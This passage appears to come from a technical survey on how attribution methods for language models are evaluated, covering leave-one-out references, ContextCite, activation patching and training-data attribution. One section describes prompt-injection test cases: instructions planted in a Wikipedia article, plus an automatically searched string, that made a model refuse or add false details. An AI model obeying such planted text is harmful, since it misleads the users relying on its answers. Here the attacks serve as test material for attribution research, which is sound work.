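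### The circularity objection

Exact leave-one-out has the highest possible top-1 drop by definition. ContextCite has a weaker advantage on LDS, because it fits a linear model to random deletions and LDS checks linear predictions of random deletions. Trinh and colleagues argue that both measures tend to favour methods whose scoring resembles the test.

Suppose only three sentences in a context of twelve affect the answer. Sentence A always adds 1.0 to the log-probability. Sentences B and C state the same fact, and the log-probability falls by 5.0 only if both are missing. One method uses leave-one-out scores, and another gives each sentence its average effect over all subsets of the others:

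| | Leave-one-out | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scores of B and C | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Average precision against leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Top-1 drop | 1.0 | 0 |
| Top-2 drop | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| LDS | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Each method wins two of the four tests, although neither has made an error in computing its own quantity.

ContextCite's scores are close to the average effect because they estimate what a source adds when about half of the others are missing. The method keeps each source with a probability of one half, converts the response's probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. The weights are the attribution scores. In a context of 41 sentences, the chance that a random draw omits exactly one is about 1 in 54 billion, so in practice the draws never include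 a leave-one-out deletion.

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues say that ContextCite's linear model approximates leave-one-out attributions, which would make a low mAP an estimation error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as a global model, meant to predict the effect of arbitrary deletions and not only small ones, in which case a low mAP may just mean that ContextCite estimates a different quantity from leave-one-out. A tester could check this by fitting the linear model to more random deletions. If its LDS improves but its mAP against leave-one-out doesn't, the method is probably getting better at estimating that different quantity.

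The best reply to the circularity objection is that a comparison is legitimate once the tester has stated the target quantity. Liu and colleagues state that they want the target model's leave-one-out scores. The perfect mAP of exact leave-one-out then marks the top of the scale and doesn't imply that leave-one-out is the best explanation. The objection still applies to anyone who concludes from the same mAP that ContextCite is less faithful in general.

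LDS is also a less circular test of ContextCite than the top-1 drop, because a linear model can fail to predict deletions it hasn't seen. LDS was lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do. They suggest holding back a few random deletions from the fit and calculating LDS on those before trusting the scores for a response.

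### Two versions of relevance propagation

You et al. compared leave-one-out with deletion tests for two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method from the earlier x₁·x₂·x₃ example. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by vectors called values. AttnLRP divides the relevance between the weights and the values, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values.

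They tested both on BERT, an older language model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. SST contains single sentences and IMDB contains whole reviews. For each method, they removed tokens from most to least relevant (MoRF) and from least to most relevant (LeRF). The LeRF curve uses the same inputs as an insertion curve in reverse order. A low MoRF value and a high LeRF value are good, so they also report the difference, Δ = LeRF − MoRF:

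| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | LeRF | MoRF | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly higher Δ. AttnLRP's advantage in Δ comes entirely from the deletion curve, since CP-LRP does better on LeRF. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on every measure.

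The difference of 0.04 in Δ between the two versions on SST is weak evidence. You et al. also tried using CP-LRP's rule in only some of BERT's twelve layers. Using it in layers 2 to 12 gave a Δ of 0.98. Adding layer 1 lowered Δ to 0.79, a change almost five times the difference between the two versions, while the correlation with leave-one-out stayed at 0.52. The highest correlation, 0.55, came from using the rule in layers 7 to 12, where Δ was only 0.77.

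On IMDB, leave-one-out's own ranking has less than half of CP-LRP's Δ. Many words in a long review often express the same opinion, so deleting any one of them may change little. The units also don't match, because the IMDB curves remove blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores come from single tokens.

In another experiment, on small image classifiers, You and colleagues included integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on a path from a blank input to the real one. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave the same scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. But the correlation between the two methods was −0.37, so methods that both pass this formal check can still disagree.

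### Removing equal amounts of text

Some tests avoid all-or-nothing deletion by treating attribution scores as probabilities. If a token scores 0.8, the test keeps its embedding with probability 0.8 and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this is unfair to methods with low average scores, because the test keeps less of the text for them.

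For example, suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and another gives them the squares of those scores: 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25. Both rank the words in the same order, but on average the test keeps 2.8 words for one method and only 2.06 for the other. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

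(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. The two methods in the example then have identical scores at every π. Repeating the test over a range of π gives a curve that shows whether one method does better only when little of the text remains.

With the correction, no method dominated the test that keeps high-scoring tokens. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the test that removes them. The paper also includes versions of the tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values, which isolates the content of the removed tokens. But a real deletion changes the attention weights too, so those versions are further from leave-one-out.

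The top-k drop fixes the number of sources but not the number of words, so a method that favours long sentences removes more text and may get a larger drop for that reason. A tester can check for this by comparing methods with equal numbers of words removed. The power formula is harder to apply to leave-one-out scores because it needs scores between 0 and 1. The tester would have to rescale negative scores first, and the choice of rescaling could affect the result.

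### Measuring correct answers

Trinh and colleagues replaced response probability with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B. Their benchmark has 1,987 questions about cybersecurity, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from the held-back documents. GPT-4o picked the most relevant passages and joined them into continuous text.

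Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen 3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. The researchers could therefore compare attributions for the same passages before and after each model had learned some of their content.

On the base model, they call the accuracy gained from the full context the gain, and calculate

utility = (accuracy with the top k alone − accuracy with no context) / gain

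removal impact = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top k) / gain

The base-model score is the geometric mean of utility and removal impact. The consistency score is the rank-biased overlap between a method's rankings on the base and fine-tuned models. The preservation score is the harmonic mean of these two scores, so a method needs to do well on both to get a high preservation score.

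These are the results for Qwen 3 8B with k = 1, next to the top-1 drop and LDS on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with Wikipedia articles:

| Method | Top-1 drop | LDS | Base-model score | Consistency | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 92.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| AttriBoT | 92.7 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TracLLM | 44.2 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
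| TokenShapley | 48.4 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

TracLLM has the smallest top-1 drop but the highest base-model score. Across the three models and k = 1 to 3, it has the highest base-model score in seven of nine cases and the best average preservation score. Trinh and colleagues conclude that probability-based measures are not enough on their own.

The ranking does change, but the cause is uncertain. The data may explain part of the difference, because the accuracy measures come from the cybersecurity questions, while the top-1 drop and LDS come from other datasets. The accuracy test may also favour TracLLM by construction. TracLLM scores a passage partly by how much the passage raises the response's probability when it is the only context, and utility measures nearly the same thing. A removal test would favour leave-one-out in the same way.

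The Llama results are also coarse. All 18 utility and removal-impact values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are rounded multiples of one eighth. This suggests that the context raised accuracy by only eight of the smallest steps the experiment recorded. If so, utilities of 0.38 and 0.50 are only one step apart.

Consistency between the base and fine-tuned models ranges from 0.34 to 0.56, which Trinh and colleagues treat as a weakness of the methods. They want a supporting passage to keep its rank whether or not the model has already learned its content. Someone who wants to know the effect of deletion should expect the rank to drop once the model has learned the content, because the model then relies less on the passage. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM did fall after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's barely changed, probably because it compares the model's internal states instead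 of using the response's probability.

### A result that exact leave-one-out rules out

ContextCite has a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT on three datasets with Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | ContextCite, Llama | AttriBoT, Llama | ContextCite, Qwen 8B | AttriBoT, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 64.2 | 38.9 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
| HotpotQA | 41.7 | 23.3 | 45.2 | 92.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 52.8 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 104.9 |
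| MS MARCO | 47.5 | 49.9 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| Natural Questions | 34.1 | 34.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

The formula Trinh and colleagues give for AttriBoT is exact leave-one-out, which no other method can outscore when k = 1. This is true for every response, so it is also true for the average over the same responses, and an unlucky sample can't explain the result.

The paper doesn't state AttriBoT's settings, so the test may have used one of its approximations. That could easily account for the difference of 0.3 on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarise. It is a less convincing explanation for HotpotQA, where removing five sources gives a drop of 86.8 for ContextCite and only 31.8 for AttriBoT. TracLLM, which searches for sources differently, gives almost the same drop as AttriBoT, at 32.6.

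A likelier explanation is that the ContextCite figures come from different responses or a different scale. On the top three datasets in the table, ContextCite's drops are nearly the same for Llama and Qwen, while AttriBoT's are about two to four times as large for Qwen as for Llama. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so scoring longer responses for one method would distort the comparison. This is a guess, but if it is right, it affects the Qwen 8B results on those datasets too.

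The results on MS MARCO and Natural Questions look more comparable and fit the theory. For all three models on both datasets, AttriBoT has the larger top-1 drop, by 0.4% to 5%, and ContextCite has the larger top-3 and top-5 drops, as expected if some of the evidence is repeated.

ContextCite also has the highest LDS in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset, and AttriBoT is always second. The gap between them is at most 0.05 in eleven combinations, and the other four are all among the doubtful comparisons. So for ordinary question answering, scores from single deletions seem to predict the effect of random deletions almost as well as scores fitted to random deletions.

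### Cases with a known answer

A tester can hide a sentence containing an invented code among eleven unrelated sentences and ask the model for the code. The model can't have learned the code in training and no other sentence contains it, so a correct answer must depend on that sentence. Every removal test should agree in this case. The test is useful for catching bugs in a method's implementation, but it is so easy that it doesn't separate good methods from mediocre ones.

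Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead planted an instruction in a Wikipedia article, telling the model to refuse the question, say something false or otherwise change its answer. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence first more than 95% of the time. This test is valid only if the planted text had its intended effect. In one version, they therefore kept only the 22 of 1,000 attempts in which a computer search found a string that made the model refuse.

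Even when an attack succeeds, the planted sentence may account for only part of the response. In one case, it told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The model added this false detail, but the rest of its answer came from the article. ContextCite did not rank the planted sentence first, which isn't clearly an error, because other sentences may have had more influence on the answer as a whole. It would have been fairer to test attribution for only the words "10-ball".

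Test cases built with planted text can also expose the weakness of leave-one-out, as the five planted instructions in the TracLLM experiment did. A tester can look for the same failure with much less compute by planting two copies of a code.

Trinh and colleagues built a harder test, in which a method has to label each passage as new to the model or already learned. The two groups are the same size, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. TokenShapley on Llama had the highest accuracy, 0.52. Changing the threshold didn't help, because the AUC stayed near 0.5.

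This doesn't show that the methods misjudge the effect of deleting a passage. The test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the base model doesn't, so deleting a passage of either kind may change little, and a correct leave-one-out score could be low for both. The label records which documents a passage came from, not whether the model used it to answer. The test is still good evidence that attribution scores can't separate memory from context, so a low score doesn't mean the model already knew the information.

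### Human labels

Liu and colleagues report a 10% loss in mAP against HotpotQA's human labels. That loss is relative to exact leave-one-out, which doesn't match the labels perfectly either. Two methods can agree equally well with the labels and still disagree with each other. For example, annotators might mark sentences 3 and 9 of a context when the target model's two outliers are sentences 3 and 7. Exact leave-one-out ranks sentences 3, 7 and 9 at the top, in that order. A proxy ranks sentences 9, 5 and 3 at the top, in that order, and sentence 7 last of twelve. Both have an average precision of 0.83 against the labels, but the proxy's average precision against the target model's outliers is 0.25.

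Human labels are therefore a poor test of whether a proxy has captured the target model's peculiarities, including its mistakes.

### Which test fits which question

| Test | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| mAP against leave-one-out | Which single deletions affect this response most? | Repeated evidence |
| Top-k drop | How much does the response depend on these k sources together? | Everything below rank k |
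| LDS | Do the scores predict what happens when many sources are missing? | Errors of scale, such as double counting |
| Deletion and insertion curves | Is the whole ranking in a useful order? | Effects specific to nearly complete contexts |
| Task accuracy | Do the chosen passages lead to a correct answer? | The causes of wrong answers |
| Built cases | Does the method find a cause that someone planted? | How it behaves on ordinary text |
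| Human labels | Does the method find what a reader would need? | Whether the model used it |

Once a tester has computed a leave-one-out reference, adding the top-3 drop takes only one more pass per method and example. If a method has a low mAP but a larger top-3 drop than exact leave-one-out, it has probably found repeated evidence. Deleting its top sources separately and then together will confirm this.

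## Does the procedure carry over to model components and training data?

A tester can also remove one component of a network, measure the change in the output and use the result to check methods that need less compute. The procedure is harder to apply to training data, because removing an example means retraining the model, and two training runs can give different models even on identical data.

### Patching one component

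A component is a part of the network, such as an attention head or a single neuron, and its activation is the value it computes for a given input. Later layers need some value from it, so the tester has to put something in its place. Activation patching uses the value that the same component computes for a different prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used one prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and another that does the same for Beijing:

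1. The model reads the Beijing prompt, and the tester stores all the activations.
2. The model reads the Barcelona prompt, and the tester records the log-probability of "Spain".
3. The model reads the Barcelona prompt again, but the tester overwrites one component's activation with its Beijing value. Later layers then work from the altered value.
4. The tester subtracts the new log-probability from the one in step 2 and takes the absolute value.

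This is the leave-one-out formula with a component in place of a source, except that it takes the absolute value. Kramár and colleagues ignore the sign because they want to find every component with a large effect, including those that make "Spain" less likely.

For model components, the choice of the second prompt matters as much as the choice between deletion and replacement does for text. A component that responds only to the city-and-country format should score near zero here, because its activation is similar for both prompts.

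Patching scores can be evidence about a mechanism, unlike leave-one-out scores for context. For example, two networks that compute x₁·x₂·x₃ in different orders get the same scores for their inputs, even though only one of them has a component that computes x₁·x₂.

### Approximating billions of patches

Each patch takes one forward pass, as each deleted source does, but there are far more components than sources. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

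estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient

The gradient measures how fast the loss, here the negative log-probability of "Spain", changes with that activation. The estimate would be exact if the rest of the network were linear.

Kramár and colleagues assume the tester will then patch the highest-ranked components one by one to confirm them. They measure compute as the number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. This measure can favour a different method than average precision does. In the earlier *Petrel* example, the method with the higher average precision took longer to find both important sentences.

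"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" compares attribution patching (AtP) with patching components in arbitrary order, patching random subsets of them, and two ways of patching them in groups, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP found the largest effects with much less compute. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

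AtP's false positives do little harm because the checks expose them. Missed components are a bigger problem, and Kramár and colleagues found two main causes.

Attribution patching (AtP) can underestimate the effect of patching a key when attention is saturated, because the softmax function that produces attention weights is almost flat when one weight is close to 1. Suppose a weight is 0.99995 on the first prompt and patching a key would lower it to 0.12. The gradient at the starting point is so small that AtP would predict a fall of about 0.0006. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them fixes this. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

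AtP can miss a component when its direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.0, the total is 1.0, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 25% gives a total of zero. The remedy, GradDrop, disrupts the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. The extra computation can outweigh the benefit when cancellation hasn't hidden any components. AtP with both remedies is called AtP\*.

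GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if the direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also test the ones it ranks low. They patch random subsets of these components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of the subsets that don't. They then use a statistical test to turn the differences into an upper limit on the effect of any component AtP\* has missed. The limit is reliable only if the components' effects are roughly additive. A similar check would suit proxy pruning in long contexts. After cutting 400 sources to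 ten, a tester could delete random subsets of the other 390.

If a later component compensates for the patched one, the reference score understates the patched component's contribution, just as a duplicate sentence lowers a leave-one-out score.

### When an approximation beats the exact scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, score methods by joint effects instead. They look for circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them that carry out a task. A method ranks the connections, and the tester keeps the top-ranked ones and patches all the others. With m as the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to the second prompt, the faithfulness of a circuit is

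f = (m with the circuit − m with everything patched) / (m of the full model − m with everything patched)

The tester calculates f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The area between the resulting curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance, where 0 is best. A second measure, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that help the model perform the task.

The table gives the distance for three cases. In the names task, the model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The last column is for a small model that the experimenters trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the AUC for recovering that circuit's connections, so higher is better:

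| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 0.5B, names | Qwen 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| AtP for connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| AtP with gradients from five steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

If exact patching scores were the reference, exact patching would get a perfect mAP. In the published results, it comes first once, is far behind its own approximations twice, and does worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because the effects of patching connections separately may not predict the effect of patching them together. The second explanation is incomplete, because AtP also scores each connection separately. Using fewer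 examples may matter more, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

The area under the faithfulness curve is still used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that was built on the benchmark and scored circuits by this area.

### Predicted and measured effects of internal features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can often give a feature a meaning, such as "praise". *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing these features.

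The experimenters used film reviews, GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict a review's sentiment from the features. They then used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output. For the reference, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

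For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another on 116 commonly active features, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect measured when the experimenters increased each feature, and none reliably predicted the effect's direction. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

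The experimenters also set features to zero for 100 reviews, which is closer to leaving out a source. The table gives average rank correlations between SHAP scores and measured effects for the linear probe:

| Comparison | SHAP for that review | SHAP averaged over reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, all candidate features | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Size of effect, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
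| Signed effect, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 |

Zeroing an inactive feature has no effect, so the scores in the top row largely reflect how well a method identifies which features are active. When only active features are compared, the individual scores no longer predict the size of the effect better than the averages do, but they still predict its direction better.

SHAP explains the probe, but the reference comes from GPT-2, whose later layers may use different features. The low correlations therefore don't show that SHAP explains the probe badly. Testing a method on one model against another model's leave-one-out scores has the same problem. A cleaner test would also measure how each change affects the probe's own output.

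### Leaving out a training example

For training data, each source is one training example, and its leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output after retraining without it. But retraining also changes the output for other reasons, such as different starting weights or a different order of examples. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) therefore describes the reference as an expected value, which the tester estimates by averaging over several training runs.

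Suppose this random variation has a standard deviation ten times the effect of removing one example. Averaging 800 runs with the example and 800 without it would still leave a standard error of half the effect. Pairing runs that share starting weights and data order, one with the example and one without, helps if their outputs vary together. With a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, 80 pairs would give the same precision.

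*LoRIF* (2026) shows how quickly the number of training runs grows. The experiment used 1,024 short training sequences from Wikipedia, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 paired seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. Scoring all 1,024 sequences the same way would have taken 51,250. However, each trained model can be used for any number of queries, whereas a forward pass with one source missing applies to only one response. The 2,550 runs gave averaged scores for 487 queries.

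The effects of removing a single training example are real but hard to detect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) removed single examples from a small dataset about concrete and found a correlation near zero between predicted and measured outputs. The correlation rose after averaging over a very large number of seeds. When only a few models are retrained, a low correlation may therefore reflect a noisy reference more than a bad method.

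### Why random subsets work better

Removing many training examples at once changes a model's output more than removing one, so less of the measured difference is noise. Most tests now train models on random subsets of the data and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the models' measured outputs and those the attribution method predicts.

An invented case shows the difference. Let 1,000 training examples have independent effects that simply add up, and let the noise in each training run be ten times the typical effect of one example. Even a method that knew every effect exactly would reach only these correlations with the measured outputs:

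| What the tester leaves out | One run per subset | Average of five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| A random half | 0.85 | 0.96 |

*Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports a matching pattern in real experiments, where LDS drops sharply if each subset omits only one example.

Using subsets reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that testers commonly average about five runs per subset, and that all queries share those runs. The queries' errors are therefore correlated, so averaging over more queries won't remove the noise. The attribution scores can also be random, for example when a method compresses gradients by random projection.

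To score well on LDS, a method must also do more than rank the top examples correctly. LDS sums the scores of every example in a subset, so one very wrong score can spoil many predictions, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. Someone who wants to find a few influential documents can instead test a method by removing its top choices, retraining and measuring the drop, much like the top-k drop for context.

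### What influence functions approximate

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. For a training set of N examples, the estimated rise in the loss on a test case when example z is removed is

(1/N) · (gradient of the test loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change in each direction. The formula works well for simple models with a single best solution, but neural networks have many solutions, and training usually stops before reaching any of them.

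Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- Influence functions start from the trained network, while retraining starts from scratch.
- A damping term, which keeps H invertible, also keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Retraining an unfinished network includes the effect of further training, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
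- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Practical methods only approximate the product with H⁻¹.

The last two are errors. The first three, which accounted for most of the mismatch, arise because influence functions approximate a quantity other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes what happens if someone raises the trained network's loss on one example while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training data.

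On five image classifiers, influence scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. The retraining figures come from single runs for 20 deleted examples, so some of the mismatch is probably noise. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later adopted the PBRF interpretation for large language models.

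Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as a reference for influence functions. That makes sense for comparing ways to approximate H⁻¹, because everyone agrees on the target. It is less convincing for someone deciding whether to drop a document from the next training run, because they need to know what retraining would do.

### Current benchmarks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) replaces the removal reference with three practical tasks: selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best on all three, and the results were sensitive to how each task was set up.

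In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the set-up one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. If N documents teach a fact, a method's score is the fraction of those documents that it ranks in its top N.

Repetition made attribution less accurate here, as it does in context attribution. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the recall of TRAK, a widely used gradient method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of EK-FAC, an influence-function method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25, an old search formula that matches words, worked well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

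Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to averaging over whole documents when only a few tokens contain the fact. The usual loss also multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token, so the gradient for a token the model has learned to predict with probability 0.99 is scaled to a hundredth. Using log-odds instead removes that factor. For a simple gradient method with 50 documents per fact and the irrelevant documents included, recall was 0.01. It rose to 0.30 when only each document's top ten tokens were scored, to 0.35 with log-odds alone, and to 1.00 with both.

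These labels record which documents teach a fact, but they don't measure the effect of removing those documents. If 50 documents cover the same function, removing any one of them may change nothing. The irrelevant documents might also help the model answer by teaching it the question format, so a method that ranks them highly isn't necessarily wrong about influence.

Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREx, an existing set of facts and documents. They removed each method's top-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds and measured the fall in accuracy. At the largest removal budget, using log-odds increased the fall in accuracy for TRAK from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC, log-odds and top-token scoring together increased it from 30% to 46%. This is better evidence that the changes help find influential documents, although top-token scoring mattered much less than it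 did on the invented facts.

### Choosing a measure in each setting

| | Context | Model components | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one reference score | One forward pass | One forward pass for each pair of prompts | At least one training run, usually many |
| Noise for a fixed set-up | Rounding only | Rounding only | Often larger than the effect of one example |
| Usual spread of effects | A few large ones | A few large ones among millions or billions | Many small ones, unless few documents teach a fact |
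| Suitable measure | mAP | Cost of finding the top K, or joint patching | LDS, or removing the top choices and retraining |

mAP could also work for components in a model small enough to patch exhaustively. The difficulty is deciding where "important" ends among millions of scores, and Kramár and colleagues avoid this by reporting the cost for many values of K.

For single training examples, mAP against retraining scores is usually a bad choice. If noise is ten times the typical effect, an outlier test will mostly select examples whose scores stand out by chance. Sampling makes this worse, because a random 50 of 1,024 examples has a 5% chance of including the one that matters most for a given query. mAP is useful when the tester knows by construction which documents the model learned a fact from, but it then measures whether a method finds those documents, which may not be the ones whose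 removal changes the output.
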